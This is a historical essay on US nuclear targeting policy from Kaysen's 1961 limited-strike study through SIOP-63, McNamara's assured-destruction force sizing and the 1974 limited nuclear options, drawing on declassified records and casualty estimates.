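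He proposed preparing a surprise attack on the forces that could reach the United States. The bombers' home bases made up 46 aiming points, the bases through which they would stage made up 26, and the intercontinental missile sites made up 16. National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a summary by Major William Smith of General Maxwell Taylor's staff, shows how Kaysen got from these 88 points to a small number of bombers:

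1. The 26 staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62 points.
2. Twenty-one bombers could each hit two points that were close together, which saved 21 aircraft and left a need for 41.
3. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the force on the way, so 55 bombers had to set out.

The 41 bombers would fly low across the Soviet border at many places and reach their first targets within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen expected fewer than a million Soviet deaths, and probably not many more than 500,000, if the weapons exploded in the air.

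The estimate depended on uncertain assumptions. Kaysen allowed for eight missile sites, but the United States could target only four of them at the time. He called the loss rate "quite arbitrary". He also left the missiles that threatened Europe for later attacks, or hoped that the threat to Soviet cities would deter the Soviets from using them. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could survive and reach the United States. Even a few megatons on the largest American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people.

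The small size of the raid made surprise possible but left little margin for failure. Suppose each of the 55 bombers had a fixed route and a one in four chance of being lost. Fourteen of the 41 routes would have two bombers and the rest only one, so on average no bomber would get through on seven or eight routes. SIOP-62 avoided such gaps by sending several weapons to each target, but this gave up most of the chance of surprise.

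*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) traces what happened to the proposal. On 19 September, Taylor, the president's military representative, gave Kennedy Smith's summary and sent Lemnitzer questions about a limited first strike, false alarms, and attacks that would spare cities, China or Eastern Europe. Power met Kennedy the next day, but the brief surviving record includes no discussion of an alternative plan. Power doubted the latest intelligence estimate of about 20 Soviet missile pads. He recommended striking first if war became inevitable and the United States had located the key targets.

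Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence". He agreed that flexibility was desirable, but said that forces unlikely to survive an attack could not be held back. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's plan. Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, which was already an option in SIOP-62. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline.

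In an interview 25 years later for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen called the study a "back of the envelope calculation" he had made with Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official. He said neither of them had thought carrying out the attack was a good idea. He had been firmer in his memorandum, where he wrote that the United States should be prepared to start a general war with a first strike of this kind and included a draft order for detailed plans.

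Kaysen's interviewer asked about colleagues who had criticised the study, including Marcus Raskin and Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kaysen accepted that making a plan could be a first step towards using it. But he thought a president whose only option was a very large attack might be more likely to order it. By 1986 he was no longer sure there was a sensible answer to how small a useful nuclear strike could be.

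### Three tasks and five options

The guidance for SIOP-63 divided targets into three tasks. Task I was to destroy or neutralise nuclear forces. Task II covered other military targets outside major cities, such as tactical air bases and transport. In both, planners were to limit damage to people and industry. Task III covered military forces in cities, along with selected industry and government controls. The planners spent about two months working out what the general statements in the guidance meant.

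Strategic Air Command describes how the Joint Chiefs combined the tasks into five options.

| Option | When the president would use it | Tasks carried out | Weapons held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Preemption | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| II | Preemption | I and II | Those for Task III |
| III | Tactical warning of a Soviet attack | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| IV | Tactical warning | I and II | Those for Task III |
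| V | Tactical warning | I, II and III | None |

On paper, this gave McNamara most of what he had asked for. Four of the five options spared cities and held back the weapons that could threaten them. But the planners did not treat the options equally. They thought option III, the smallest form of retaliation, was unlikely to be used and assigned forces to it last. Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order it. Option V, the largest, had the highest priority because it took precedence over the withholds.

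The reserve was also weak. Planners had so few missiles that they needed them for early strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, which left a reserve made up mainly of aircraft assigned to cities. This reserve would be available chiefly if the United States struck first and destroyed enough of the Soviet nuclear force, but McNamara's strategy required it most after a Soviet attack.

The staff's historians nevertheless counted as many as 4,000 courses of action. A president could pick an option, spare particular countries, use only the alert force, or leave out the forces of the overseas commands. The historians do not show their calculation, but five options combined with ten independent yes-or-no choices would make 5,120 variants. Most of the president's choices changed how many weapons the forces used or which countries they hit. They did not give him a small attack of the kind Kaysen had proposed.

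The size of the smallest option in 1962 is still secret. By 1969, when the plan had the same five options, the preemptive attack on Soviet nuclear forces used about 1,750 weapons. Burr concludes that SIOP-63 did not provide the flexibility Lemnitzer had promised, because its options still involved massive use of nuclear weapons.

McNamara later told his biographer, Deborah Shapley, that he and the president could have cut back the options in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, he also conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives". Improvised cuts would have had the same problem as in SIOP-62, because bombers still depended on earlier strikes to open their routes.

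### Where restraint gave way

The number of weapons in the plan grew even with the new options. When SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, it had 3,419 weapons, excluding those of the European command, compared with 3,267 in the September 1961 version of SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs told planners to use the available forces to "maximize" the plan's objectives and set no upper limit on damage. General Decker had objected to the same rule in the first plan.

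The guidance kept the 90 percent requirement for severe damage to nuclear sites. It also required planners to set aside enough forces to attack the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities and do "significant damage" to 70 percent of their floor space. Strategic Air Command's historians stress that this figure only determined the size of the force for Task III and was not a targeting objective. But planners still had to find targets for a force of that size. Burr, citing Raymond Garthoff's memoir, reports that they assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

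Sparing cities would also have saved fewer lives than the name of the strategy suggests. The National Security Archive cites a 1962 estimate of 70 million Soviet deaths from a no-warning attack on military and urban-industrial targets. The Defense Department estimated 55 million deaths from an attack on military targets alone, if the weapons exploded at ground level. Kaysen's estimate was much lower because it assumed an attack on only 88 points, with no ground bursts. The number of weapons and the height at which they exploded therefore mattered at least as much as whether planners labelled a target military or urban.

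The limits on fallout were the restriction that planners most clearly failed to meet. The new guidance required them to add up the fallout from successive explosions instead of counting one weapon per aiming point. They tried smaller weapons, higher bursts and different delivery vehicles, and looked into withholding more strikes and accepting less damage to targets. The plan still exceeded the limits for friendly, neutral and Eastern European areas in some circumstances. The Joint Chiefs approved it on 19 June 1962, asked the planners to keep trying, and had the Joint Staff re-examine the limits.

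Burr infers that the fallout limits may have conflicted with the damage goals and been given lower priority, though he cautions that the details are still secret. His inference is plausible because the Joint Chiefs approved a plan that broke the limits, but censors have removed the passages that might confirm it.

### The case against a selective war

The planners had good reasons to doubt that a nuclear war could be fought selectively. Strategic Air Command's historians pointed out that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would accept McNamara's reasoning and spare American cities. Kaysen had complained in 1961 that military planners assumed the Soviet Union would attack cities and never considered that American targeting might influence its choice. Neither side had much evidence. But even a Soviet leader who wanted to spare American cities would have needed a prepared plan that avoided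 them and a way to order it while under attack. He would also have had to recognise that a very large strike on his forces was meant to be restrained.

According to Burr, Soviet generals interviewed after the Cold War said they had consistently feared an American first strike in a crisis, and so for years had thought they needed to be able to strike first. SIOP-63's reserve was best protected in the preemptive options, so McNamara's strategy was best suited to the conditions Soviet commanders feared most.

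American communications were an even more immediate problem. A president who wanted to attack in stages would have to learn what the first strike had done, negotiate, and then send new orders to the forces he had held back. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, deputy director of the planning staff until January 1962, doubted that communications would work under nuclear attack and preferred to rely on commanders to do their best with what they had. His successor acknowledged the weakness but emphasised the services' efforts to build protected and duplicate systems.

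If communications failed completely, even the withholds might not apply. Under Johnson's March 1964 version of their instructions, commanders who could not reach the president could order only an attack on the whole communist bloc except Yugoslavia. They had no authority to spare China until Johnson changed the instructions in 1968, although the SIOP included that option.

These objections were stronger against bargaining after a surprise attack than against preparing a smaller attack for a crisis like Berlin, when the president and his communications would still be intact at the start. But the prospects for limiting damage were getting worse. In September 1963 General Leon Johnson, presenting a secret study of nuclear war, told Kennedy that nothing the United States did could avoid "unacceptable damage". McNamara increasingly used assured destruction to judge how large the forces should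 be, but this did not replace the SIOP's options.

### The review of 1964

In June 1964 Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, circulated a Joint Staff review of the guidance for the next plan, SIOP-64, which senior officials had requested the previous October. The Joint Staff kept the five options and supported a separate option for attacking cities. It argued that if every attack included cities, the enemy might automatically destroy American cities. This was close to McNamara's reasoning, which the Joint Chiefs had resisted three years earlier.

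The new guidance, however, raised the damage requirements, calling for a 95 percent expectation of damage to the most important nuclear targets. It also set a new limit, under which planners should generally not exceed 95 percent at any one aiming point, but it exempted the highest-priority targets. The Joint Staff acknowledged that requiring such high figures might not be an efficient use of weapons and recommended more specific instructions.

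Option V kept the broadest aim, which was to remove the enemy "from the category of a major industrial power" and destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies. The Joint Staff thought that destroying 70 percent of industrial floor space would be enough for the Soviet Union. Planners had used a floor-space percentage in 1961 to decide how many weapons to set aside for cities, and by 1964 they were using one to define when a society was no longer viable. The review also raised the possibility of measuring success mainly by population loss and only secondarily by damage to industry. It is not known whether the planners adopted this idea.

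China did not fit the standard, because 84 percent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 percent of the population, or 212 million people, would have taken what the Joint Staff called an "exorbitant weight of effort". After the 30 largest cities, each additional weapon would achieve much less. The Joint Staff therefore proposed attacking 30 cities instead of 50 and destroying 50 percent of industrial floor space instead of 70. It also proposed killing 30 percent of only the urban population, or about 34 million people by its own figures. It concluded that after such an attack China "would no longer be a viable nation".

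## Assured destruction as a measure of how many weapons to buy

McNamara used percentages of people and industry destroyed, much like those in the Joint Staff's 1964 review, to decide how many missiles and bombers the United States should buy.

The SIOP could not settle how many weapons to buy, because its planners found a target for every weapon the commanders gave them. The services had no obvious stopping point either, since each new Soviet missile site was another target and so a reason to buy more American missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), the services proposed spending $50.5 billion on these forces over fiscal years 1967 to 1971, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion.

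McNamara had wanted a middle course from the start. Major William Smith, in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*, reported in 1961 that McNamara rejected both a "full first strike capability" and "minimum deterrence", a small force meant mainly to threaten cities. The Navy had proposed minimum deterrence in 1959. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it argued that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough. McNamara objected that deterrence might fail.

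By 1964 McNamara had given the forces two purposes. The first was assured destruction. Any offensive weapons beyond those needed for it had to be justified by "damage limiting", which meant reducing harm to the United States, for example by destroying Soviet missiles before launch. These additional weapons were hard to justify because McNamara expected the Soviet Union to be able to offset American improvements at a lower cost.

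### The changing percentages

Assured destruction at first had no numerical threshold. A Pentagon draft of August 1963, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), required the ability to destroy "a sufficient fraction" of Soviet industry and population.

In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum for the president dated 3 December 1964, McNamara wrote that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack. But it seemed "reasonable" to assume that killing a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough.

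The industrial figure soon fell. In November 1965 McNamara described an attack that would destroy half of Soviet industry, although censors have removed the population figure. By December 1966 the Pentagon's example of unacceptable damage was 20 to 30 percent of the population and half of industry, counting only blast and radiation. In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara told the public that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy over a third of the population and half of industry.

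The best-known version of the assured-destruction standard is in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. By their account, the United States had to be able to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of the country's industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book reports that McNamara used the same damage estimates in his annual statements to Congress, including his January 1968 statement.

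### The flattening curve

In Enthoven and Smith's table, one hundred delivered one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry. Doubling the number to two hundred would raise the deaths to 21 percent of the population and the industrial damage to 72 percent. Beyond two hundred, additional warheads would add much less damage for their cost.

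McNamara's December 1964 memorandum contains an earlier version of the calculation, which assumes a Soviet population of 240 million with little protection from fallout.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% |
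| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% |

The gain from each doubling follows from these figures.

| Doubling | Added deaths | Added industrial damage | Deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 21 million | 15 points | 210,000 |
| 200 to 400 | 22 million | 9 points | 110,000 |
| 400 to 800 | 26 million | 3 points | 65,000 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 24 million | 3 points | 30,000 |

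The industrial curve flattens because Soviet industry was concentrated in a few places. The 50 largest cities had 52 percent of it, and the next 150 had only another 21 percent. After about 850 warheads, the attackers would be aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

McNamara used this curve to argue that 400 delivered warheads were about enough, because going from 400 to 800 would add only about ten percentage points to the share of the population killed and three to the industrial damage. The argument works well for industry, where the first 400 warheads do most of the possible damage. It is weaker for deaths, because the previous doubling, from 200 to 400, had added only nine points. Each doubling added roughly the same number of deaths, so deaths did not level off anywhere in the table. Each additional warhead did kill fewer people than the one before, but this was equally true at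 200 and at 800. To stop at 400 on the basis of deaths, McNamara had to decide how many deaths were enough.

### Where the percentages came from

Enthoven and Smith called the standard a "judgment" by McNamara, which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. In a brief explanation in 1964, McNamara said such losses would be intolerable to "any industrialized nation", but he offered no evidence about what Soviet leaders in particular valued or feared.

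The number of weapons seems to have been set before the percentages. In the State Department's 1963 *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, an official who had commented on the Pentagon's draft discussed the number of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based missile. He wrote that he expected Enthoven to "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". By the time McNamara put percentages in his 1964 memorandum, the government had already authorised a missile force far larger than the standard required. He calculated that after a Soviet first strike, these missiles could still kill 105 million people, nearly twice the 55 million he thought sufficient, and destroy 78 percent of industry.

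The change in the industrial figure supports the same conclusion. In 1965 the Pentagon redefined industrial capacity. The old index had combined total industrial output with war-supporting industries, which were concentrated in a few places, so a small attack appeared to destroy a large share of capacity. The new index counted only total output, and the estimated damage fell. At about the same time, McNamara lowered his figure for adequate destruction from two-thirds to half, which makes sense if he was describing roughly the same attack with a new index. In his cost estimates that year, he likewise defined assured destruction as the ability to deliver 400 one-megaton warheads, rather than as a percentage.

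McNamara and his staff most likely chose a level of attack near the bend in the industrial curve, judged that it would deter, and used the percentages to describe it. The curve showed where more weapons would add little, but not whether the Soviet Union would be deterred. The later standard also did not require 400 warheads, since by Enthoven and Smith's figures 200 were enough to kill 21 percent of the population and destroy far more than half of industry.

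### One measure for buying, another for targeting

McNamara did not intend to fire the whole force at cities. He wrote in 1964 that if deterrence failed, the government would have to choose targets that reduced the damage to the United States. Using every weapon to maximise urban destruction would be a poor way to do this. Once missiles had struck the cities, the bombers would kill about as many people through fallout from attacks on military targets as by attacking the remaining cities.

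The SIOP's weapons were still aimed mainly at military targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only 18 percent of the weapons in SIOP-63 were aimed at cities and industry. The magazine writes that McNamara "neglected" to change the plan when he adopted assured destruction, but his memorandum suggests that he deliberately kept the two separate.

The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, from a 1973 review of nuclear policy, explained that the Pentagon bought forces to retaliate against cities and industry, with a wide margin in case things went wrong. It was not supposed to buy weapons specifically to attack military targets. But the margin produced many more warheads than this retaliation required, and the SIOP's planners aimed the surplus at military targets.

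Because of this arrangement, the public continued to think of population and industry as the targets, while official statements named no targets and the planners put most of their effort into attacking military forces. Officials also had to change their thinking when they moved between buying weapons, where the focus was on deterring an all-out war, and planning their use, where it was on winning one. The working group thought that buyers and planners had both neglected crises and limited nuclear war as a result.

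The two policies also called for different weapons, because a missile must be very accurate to destroy a buried silo but not to destroy a city. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that assured destruction delayed improvements in accuracy and so made American missiles less effective against hardened Soviet targets. The magazine is hostile to the doctrine, but its point follows from the difference between the targets.

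The difference between assured destruction and the SIOP also affected political debate. In 1970 Nixon asked whether a president should be left with "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". This fairly criticized assured destruction as a strategy, but the SIOP had included attacks on military targets alone since 1962. Nixon was right that the president lacked a small option, but assured destruction was not the reason.

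### A limit on requests

Assured destruction was useful mainly because McNamara could use it to refuse requests for weapons. In 1964 the Air Force wanted a new bomber, the Advanced Manned Strategic Aircraft. McNamara's staff calculated what each of four types of weapon would cost if it alone were used to attack about 150 Soviet cities, which held a quarter of the country's population and two-thirds of its industry. The costs covered purchase, remaining development and five years of operation.

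| Force | Size needed against existing defences | Cost | Cost if Soviet defences improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | 540 launchers | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Polaris submarine missiles | 640 missiles | $4.0 billion | $6.2 billion |
| B-52s with a new short-range missile | 160 aircraft | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| The proposed bomber | 100 aircraft | $6.0–7.2 billion | $16–18 billion |

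The new bomber was the most expensive choice in both cases, and McNamara declined to approve its full development. This comparison was possible only because he had specified a task that all four could perform. The Air Force could still dispute the assumptions about Soviet defences, but it had to support its objections with numbers.

Other officials could use the same test against McNamara. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963), budget director Kermit Gordon cited McNamara's own analysis to question the need for more than 950 Minuteman missiles. He estimated that his proposals would save $571 million in the 1965 budget. McNamara had already refused a lower number, and the force eventually reached 1,000. The test therefore made McNamara's reasoning easier to check but did not force him to buy the smallest number of missiles that passed.

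Assured destruction's biggest weakness as a limit was that it fixed the number of warheads to be delivered, not the number to be bought. The number to be bought depended on how many weapons the Soviet Union might destroy or intercept. In 1965 McNamara's staff estimated that the ability to deliver 400 warheads would cost $16.8 billion over ten years against a Soviet force close to the intelligence estimates, and $28.5 billion against a much larger force with a missile defence. McNamara also wrote that the United States had to maintain assured destruction "regardless of the costs". Anyone who assumed a more dangerous enemy could therefore justify a larger force without changing the percentages.

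In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara planned the 1968 budget against a threat he considered unlikely, in which the Soviet Union had both an extensive missile defence and accurate missiles with several warheads each. To guard against it, he recommended putting Poseidon, a missile that could attack several targets at once, on 31 submarines, and adding multiple warheads to 400 Minuteman missiles. He kept the limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, but the number of warheads could still grow.

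### An act that nobody wanted to order

Critics objected that assured destruction measured the ability to do something no president would want to do. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973, said that a threat to destroy all Soviet cities would usually have a credibility "close to zero" if the Soviet Union had not attacked American cities. Soviet leaders could destroy American cities in return, so they might not believe that a president would start such an exchange over a smaller attack.

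McNamara's defenders could reply that he designed the test to set budgets, not to decide what a president should order in a war. This partly answers the objection, because a government can reasonably buy enough weapons for the worst case and plan separately for less severe cases. But the test gave no guidance on those other plans, and the working group found that for many years the targeting policy had little influence on what the Pentagon bought.

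The test also left out US war aims. The SIOP's guidance still called for ending a war on favourable terms, and the number of Soviet citizens killed was a poor measure of whether the United States could do that. The percentages also did not distinguish between the things Soviet leaders might value most, such as their own political control, their army or their economy. The working group wanted to threaten all three directly, but it admitted that nobody could be confident about what would deter the Soviet Union, and this uncertainty weakened the case for its own proposal as well as McNamara's.

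### Nixon's sufficiency criteria

Nixon replaced McNamara's percentages with a looser idea, "strategic sufficiency". On 24 June 1969 he issued NSDM 16, a directive with four criteria for planning the forces. The State Department's text of the 1973 report summarises them:

- The United States should maintain an assured ability to retaliate.
- Its forces should not encourage a Soviet first strike.
- The Soviet Union should not be able to do significantly more urban and industrial damage than it would suffer.
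- The United States should have a light missile defence covering the country.

The first criterion kept the central idea of assured destruction, but the summary gives no percentages for it. The third criterion compared the two sides, so the damage it required could rise with the size of the Soviet force.

In McNamara's 1964 tables, the United States would meet the third criterion if officials measured damage by industry destroyed, but not if they measured it by deaths. One hundred Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill 42 percent of Americans and destroy 39 percent of American industry. One hundred American warheads of one megaton each would kill 11 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry. To kill 42 percent of the Soviet population, the United States would have to deliver about 1,000 warheads. The death tolls differed mainly because Americans were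 more concentrated in large cities. The ten largest American cities had a quarter of the country's population, compared with 8 percent for the ten largest Soviet cities.

By 1973 the working group called the criteria "vague and subject to varying interpretations". The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had also made the fourth criterion meaningless. Because the criteria dealt only with what to buy, they left the targeting policy of the early 1960s in force.

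## Nixon, Schlesinger and limited nuclear options

Nixon learned what that policy meant in practice on 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration, when a Joint Staff officer briefed him on the SIOP at the Pentagon. Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War* reports that a National Security Council staff member said the briefing left Nixon "appalled". In May he took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post, an aircraft from which a president could direct a war. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon asked many questions and was obviously worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths".

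The plan was SIOP-4, a descendant of SIOP-63. Burr gives the size of its five options in 1971.

| Type of attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Nuclear forces outside cities, and the main command centres | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Preemption | The same, plus other military targets outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemption | The same, plus cities, industry and the military targets in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
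| Retaliation | Nuclear and other military targets outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliation | All of the above, including cities and industry | 4,000 | 6,400 |

In 1962, SIOP-63 let the president answer a Soviet attack by striking nuclear forces alone, but by 1971 the smallest retaliation also included the other military targets. He also could not use the SIOP to attack China without attacking the Soviet Union, although separate plans existed for attacking China alone.

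The 1973 working group's report, which the State Department has published, puts the smallest option at 2,500 warheads instead of 3,200 weapons. The difference may come from a later revision of the plan or a different way of counting. Either number was far too large for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who had argued for limited nuclear war in a 1957 book. He wanted the president to be able to threaten or use a few weapons in a crisis in Europe, the Middle East or Asia.

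The large attacks also no longer protected the United States. In January 1972, a committee under Kissinger concluded that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force. That year SIOP analysts estimated that if the Soviet Union struck first in an all-out war, with both sides fully prepared, 123 million Americans and 82 million Soviet citizens would die. The estimate appears in a 1977 report by Carter's Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, which Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, summarised in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*.

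### Five years from request to directive

Kissinger made his first formal request in National Security Study Memorandum (NSSM) 64, of 8 July 1969. He told Nixon he wanted "more discriminating options than the present SIOP", but his request to the Pentagon did not mention the SIOP. He asked how well American forces could deter and respond to Soviet attacks that were less than all-out, which the Pentagon could answer without designing a new option. The Pentagon's study is still secret. According to a later official history, the study found that the United States had a "good capability" to carry out a prepared attack, but that its command centres were too vulnerable and too limited to direct a limited nuclear war.

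The Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the existing plan in a report to Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird, repeating their argument that it worked only as a whole. If the United States struck a few missile bases, for example, the Soviet Union might launch its other weapons before it lost them and destroy American forces that the rest of the plan needed. As in 1961, the chiefs also thought that planning for restraint would weaken deterrence. Their example was a good argument against a small strike on missile bases, but a much weaker one against a strike on an army invading an ally. When Laird forwarded the report, Kissinger wrote on the covering memorandum, "What does this mean?"

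In March 1970 Kissinger went to Omaha to be briefed on the SIOP. General Bruce Holloway, who commanded SAC and directed the planning staff, reported that Kissinger had received the briefings well and shown interest in the plan's flexibility. Holloway added that "certain aspects of the SIOP" were "deliberately not gone into". The planners were therefore withholding parts of the plan from the official the president had put in charge of changing it. Kissinger seems to have left unconvinced. On the telephone with Elliot Richardson of the State Department, he apparently complained that the "limited options" used an "enormous number of missiles", though the record is unclear.

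That July Kissinger called the SIOP a "horror strategy" in front of Nixon, who showed little enthusiasm for ordering another study. Laird commissioned one anyway, and the Joint Chiefs took until April 1971 to finish it. None of this required the planners in Omaha to do anything. In 1973 Holloway's successor, General John Meyer, said his staff had examined some smaller attacks for "illustrative purposes" but would need a presidential directive to design real ones.

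In January 1972, Laird appointed a panel under John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, to begin the review that led to this directive. Nixon had been calling publicly for alternatives to a massive attack, and the panel had to design smaller attacks. At the same time, the Pentagon was enlarging its arsenal by deploying missiles with several warheads each, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A treaty was about to restrict those defences, so planners would have to find other targets for thousands of warheads.

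A summary of the panel's work from July 1972, *US Policy for Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, explains its reasoning. In an all-out war, attacks on Soviet forces could not reliably protect American cities, so the best hope of limiting the damage was to stop the war early. The panel called this control of escalation and made it the first priority if deterrence failed. It had four requirements:

- American attacks should have clear limits on their size, their region and the types of target.
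- The United States should hold back attacks on what Soviet leaders valued most, so that it could still threaten them.
- The weapons and communications for these later attacks should be able to survive a long war, so that the president would not feel pressed to use them early.
- The president should be able to spare the enemy's leaders and communications, so that they could control their forces and negotiate.

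If escalation continued anyway, the forces would try to leave the United States in a better position after the war by destroying the enemy's political control, remaining forces and means of economic recovery. The panel acknowledged that limited attacks could make this harder by using weapons inefficiently, giving up the massed strikes that saturated defences, and exposing the withheld forces to destruction. The Joint Chiefs had offered the panel their own revision of the NSTAP, which allowed for limited options but did not define any.

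The panel proposed that the Secretary of Defense issue its guidance in December 1972. On 26 December Laird, who was about to leave office, asked Nixon to approve the policy. Philip Odeen of the National Security Council staff agreed that targeting "for too long has been out of the President's control". But he found little detail on limited and regional attacks and recommended an interagency review, which Kissinger ordered in February 1973 as NSSM 169.

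Foster also chaired this review, so it was hardly an independent check, although State Department and CIA officials took part. The working group kept the panel's approach and added a separate class of regional options. It tested the idea with five case studies of local wars and concluded that in some of them nuclear weapons could be the most appropriate military force. It also found that the planners could already prepare small attacks but had no national policy on what the attacks should achieve. Turning a new policy into plans would take an estimated 24 months.

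In August 1973 Kissinger told the military to start planning as if Nixon had already signed a directive. The Middle East war in October, Watergate and some side issues then delayed the directive for several more months. Nixon issued it as National Security Decision Memorandum (NSDM) 242 on 17 January 1974. Kissinger had asked to sign it himself, but FAS's *Too Mild a Nuclear Option* reports that Nixon wrote back "RN will sign". The memorandum's main aim, quoted in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*, was to end a war early, on acceptable terms, and "at the lowest level of conflict feasible".

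### Schlesinger's instructions to the planners

James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, had described parts of the policy to reporters a week before Nixon signed it. The press named it the Schlesinger Doctrine, although Kissinger had pursued it for five years. Schlesinger made his full public case in his annual report that March, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006). He doubted that anyone would believe a threat to answer a limited attack by destroying Soviet cities, so he wanted "a series of measured responses to aggression". He said this did not imply major new weapons, but in 1972 he had told Kissinger's committee that limited strikes would need missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened targets.

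In April 1974 Schlesinger issued the first NUWEP, which told the planners to prepare four classes of attack. Brown's 1977 report describes them.

| Class | Attack | Where planners put it |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack options | Massive attacks on the military forces, leadership and recovery resources of the Soviet Union, China and their allies | The SIOP |
| Selected attack options | Smaller but still generally large attacks on military targets, each taken from a major option | The SIOP |
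| Limited nuclear options | Generally small attacks on fixed targets | The contingency plans of individual commands |
| Regional nuclear options | Attacks on an advancing enemy force and its support, normally with weapons already in the region | The contingency plans of individual commands |

For the major options, planners had to do moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese "war-supporting economic base". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) notes that the base, as defined in the late 1960s, produced less than a third of Soviet industrial output, and that destroying it would not have crippled the economy. If Schlesinger used the same definition, 70 percent of the base was less than a quarter of industrial output. The requirement was meant to prevent recovery, but planners could have met it without doing so.

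Schlesinger kept two rules that had made the earlier plans so large. The guidance allowed a damage expectancy of 90 percent, or higher for some attacks, and planners still counted only blast damage.

He discussed limited options only in general terms. Burr suggests this was because plausible ones were hard to invent. The planners therefore had detailed instructions for the attacks they already knew how to prepare, but little guidance on the limited ones Nixon and Kissinger had asked for.

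### Would Moscow recognise a limited attack?

The policy depended on how Soviet leaders would understand an attack on them. The NSSM 169 working group assumed that each side in a war has a limit to the losses it will accept for its aims. A small strike would show restraint, while the threat of a larger one would convince the enemy that he would lose more by continuing than his aims were worth. The group acknowledged that this might fail if the enemy would accept any loss or had no means of pausing to reconsider.

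R. Jack Smith, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, had doubted this kind of reasoning in 1969. When Kissinger asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people, Smith replied, "Once nuclear weapons start landing, the response is likely to be irrational." William Colby, the director of central intelligence in 1973, thought the Soviet Union could escalate through a misunderstanding, but Kissinger expected its leaders to "be looking for excuses not to escalate".

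General Meyer doubted that the Soviet Union would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited, especially in a crisis. The working group partly agreed. It thought escalation would be harder to control if the attack was large, struck a superpower's own territory or hit its strategic forces. The selected options were likely to meet at least some of these conditions, since planners took them from the massive attacks.

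The evidence about Soviet plans was thin. Kissinger's committee reported in 1972 that Soviet theorists considered limited nuclear conflict unlikely and unstable, and that it had no reliable evidence that Moscow planned to answer a limited attack with a limited one. The working group had seen some signs to the contrary in Warsaw Pact planning papers and Soviet exercises. An August 1974 CIA study directed by Fritz Ermarth predicted that the Soviet Union would develop some ability to fight a limited nuclear war in Europe or against China, but would be less likely to apply the idea to intercontinental attacks. This gave some support to regional options but little to a strike on the Soviet homeland.

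Winston Lord, who directed the State Department's planning staff, sent Kissinger a critical paper in December 1973. His staff did not object to flexibility, but worried that planning so many small attacks would make nuclear weapons seem routine and make American leaders overconfident. They also worried that if the Soviet Union did accept the idea of limited exchanges, it might be better at them than the United States. Kissinger called Lord's critique a "good paper" but disagreed with much of it. Kissinger's own committee had warned in 1972 that a president might find small options "more tempting" to use.

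Supporters of the policy had two main answers. General Richard Yudkin, who had worked on Air Force and RAND studies of selective attacks, accepted in 1969 that the first use of nuclear weapons would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but he believed the pressure against such an attack would remain stronger on both sides. Brown's report argued that there was no better alternative, and that even a small chance of stopping a nuclear war was worth preparing for because so much was at stake. The working group added that preparing small options did not oblige a president to use them.

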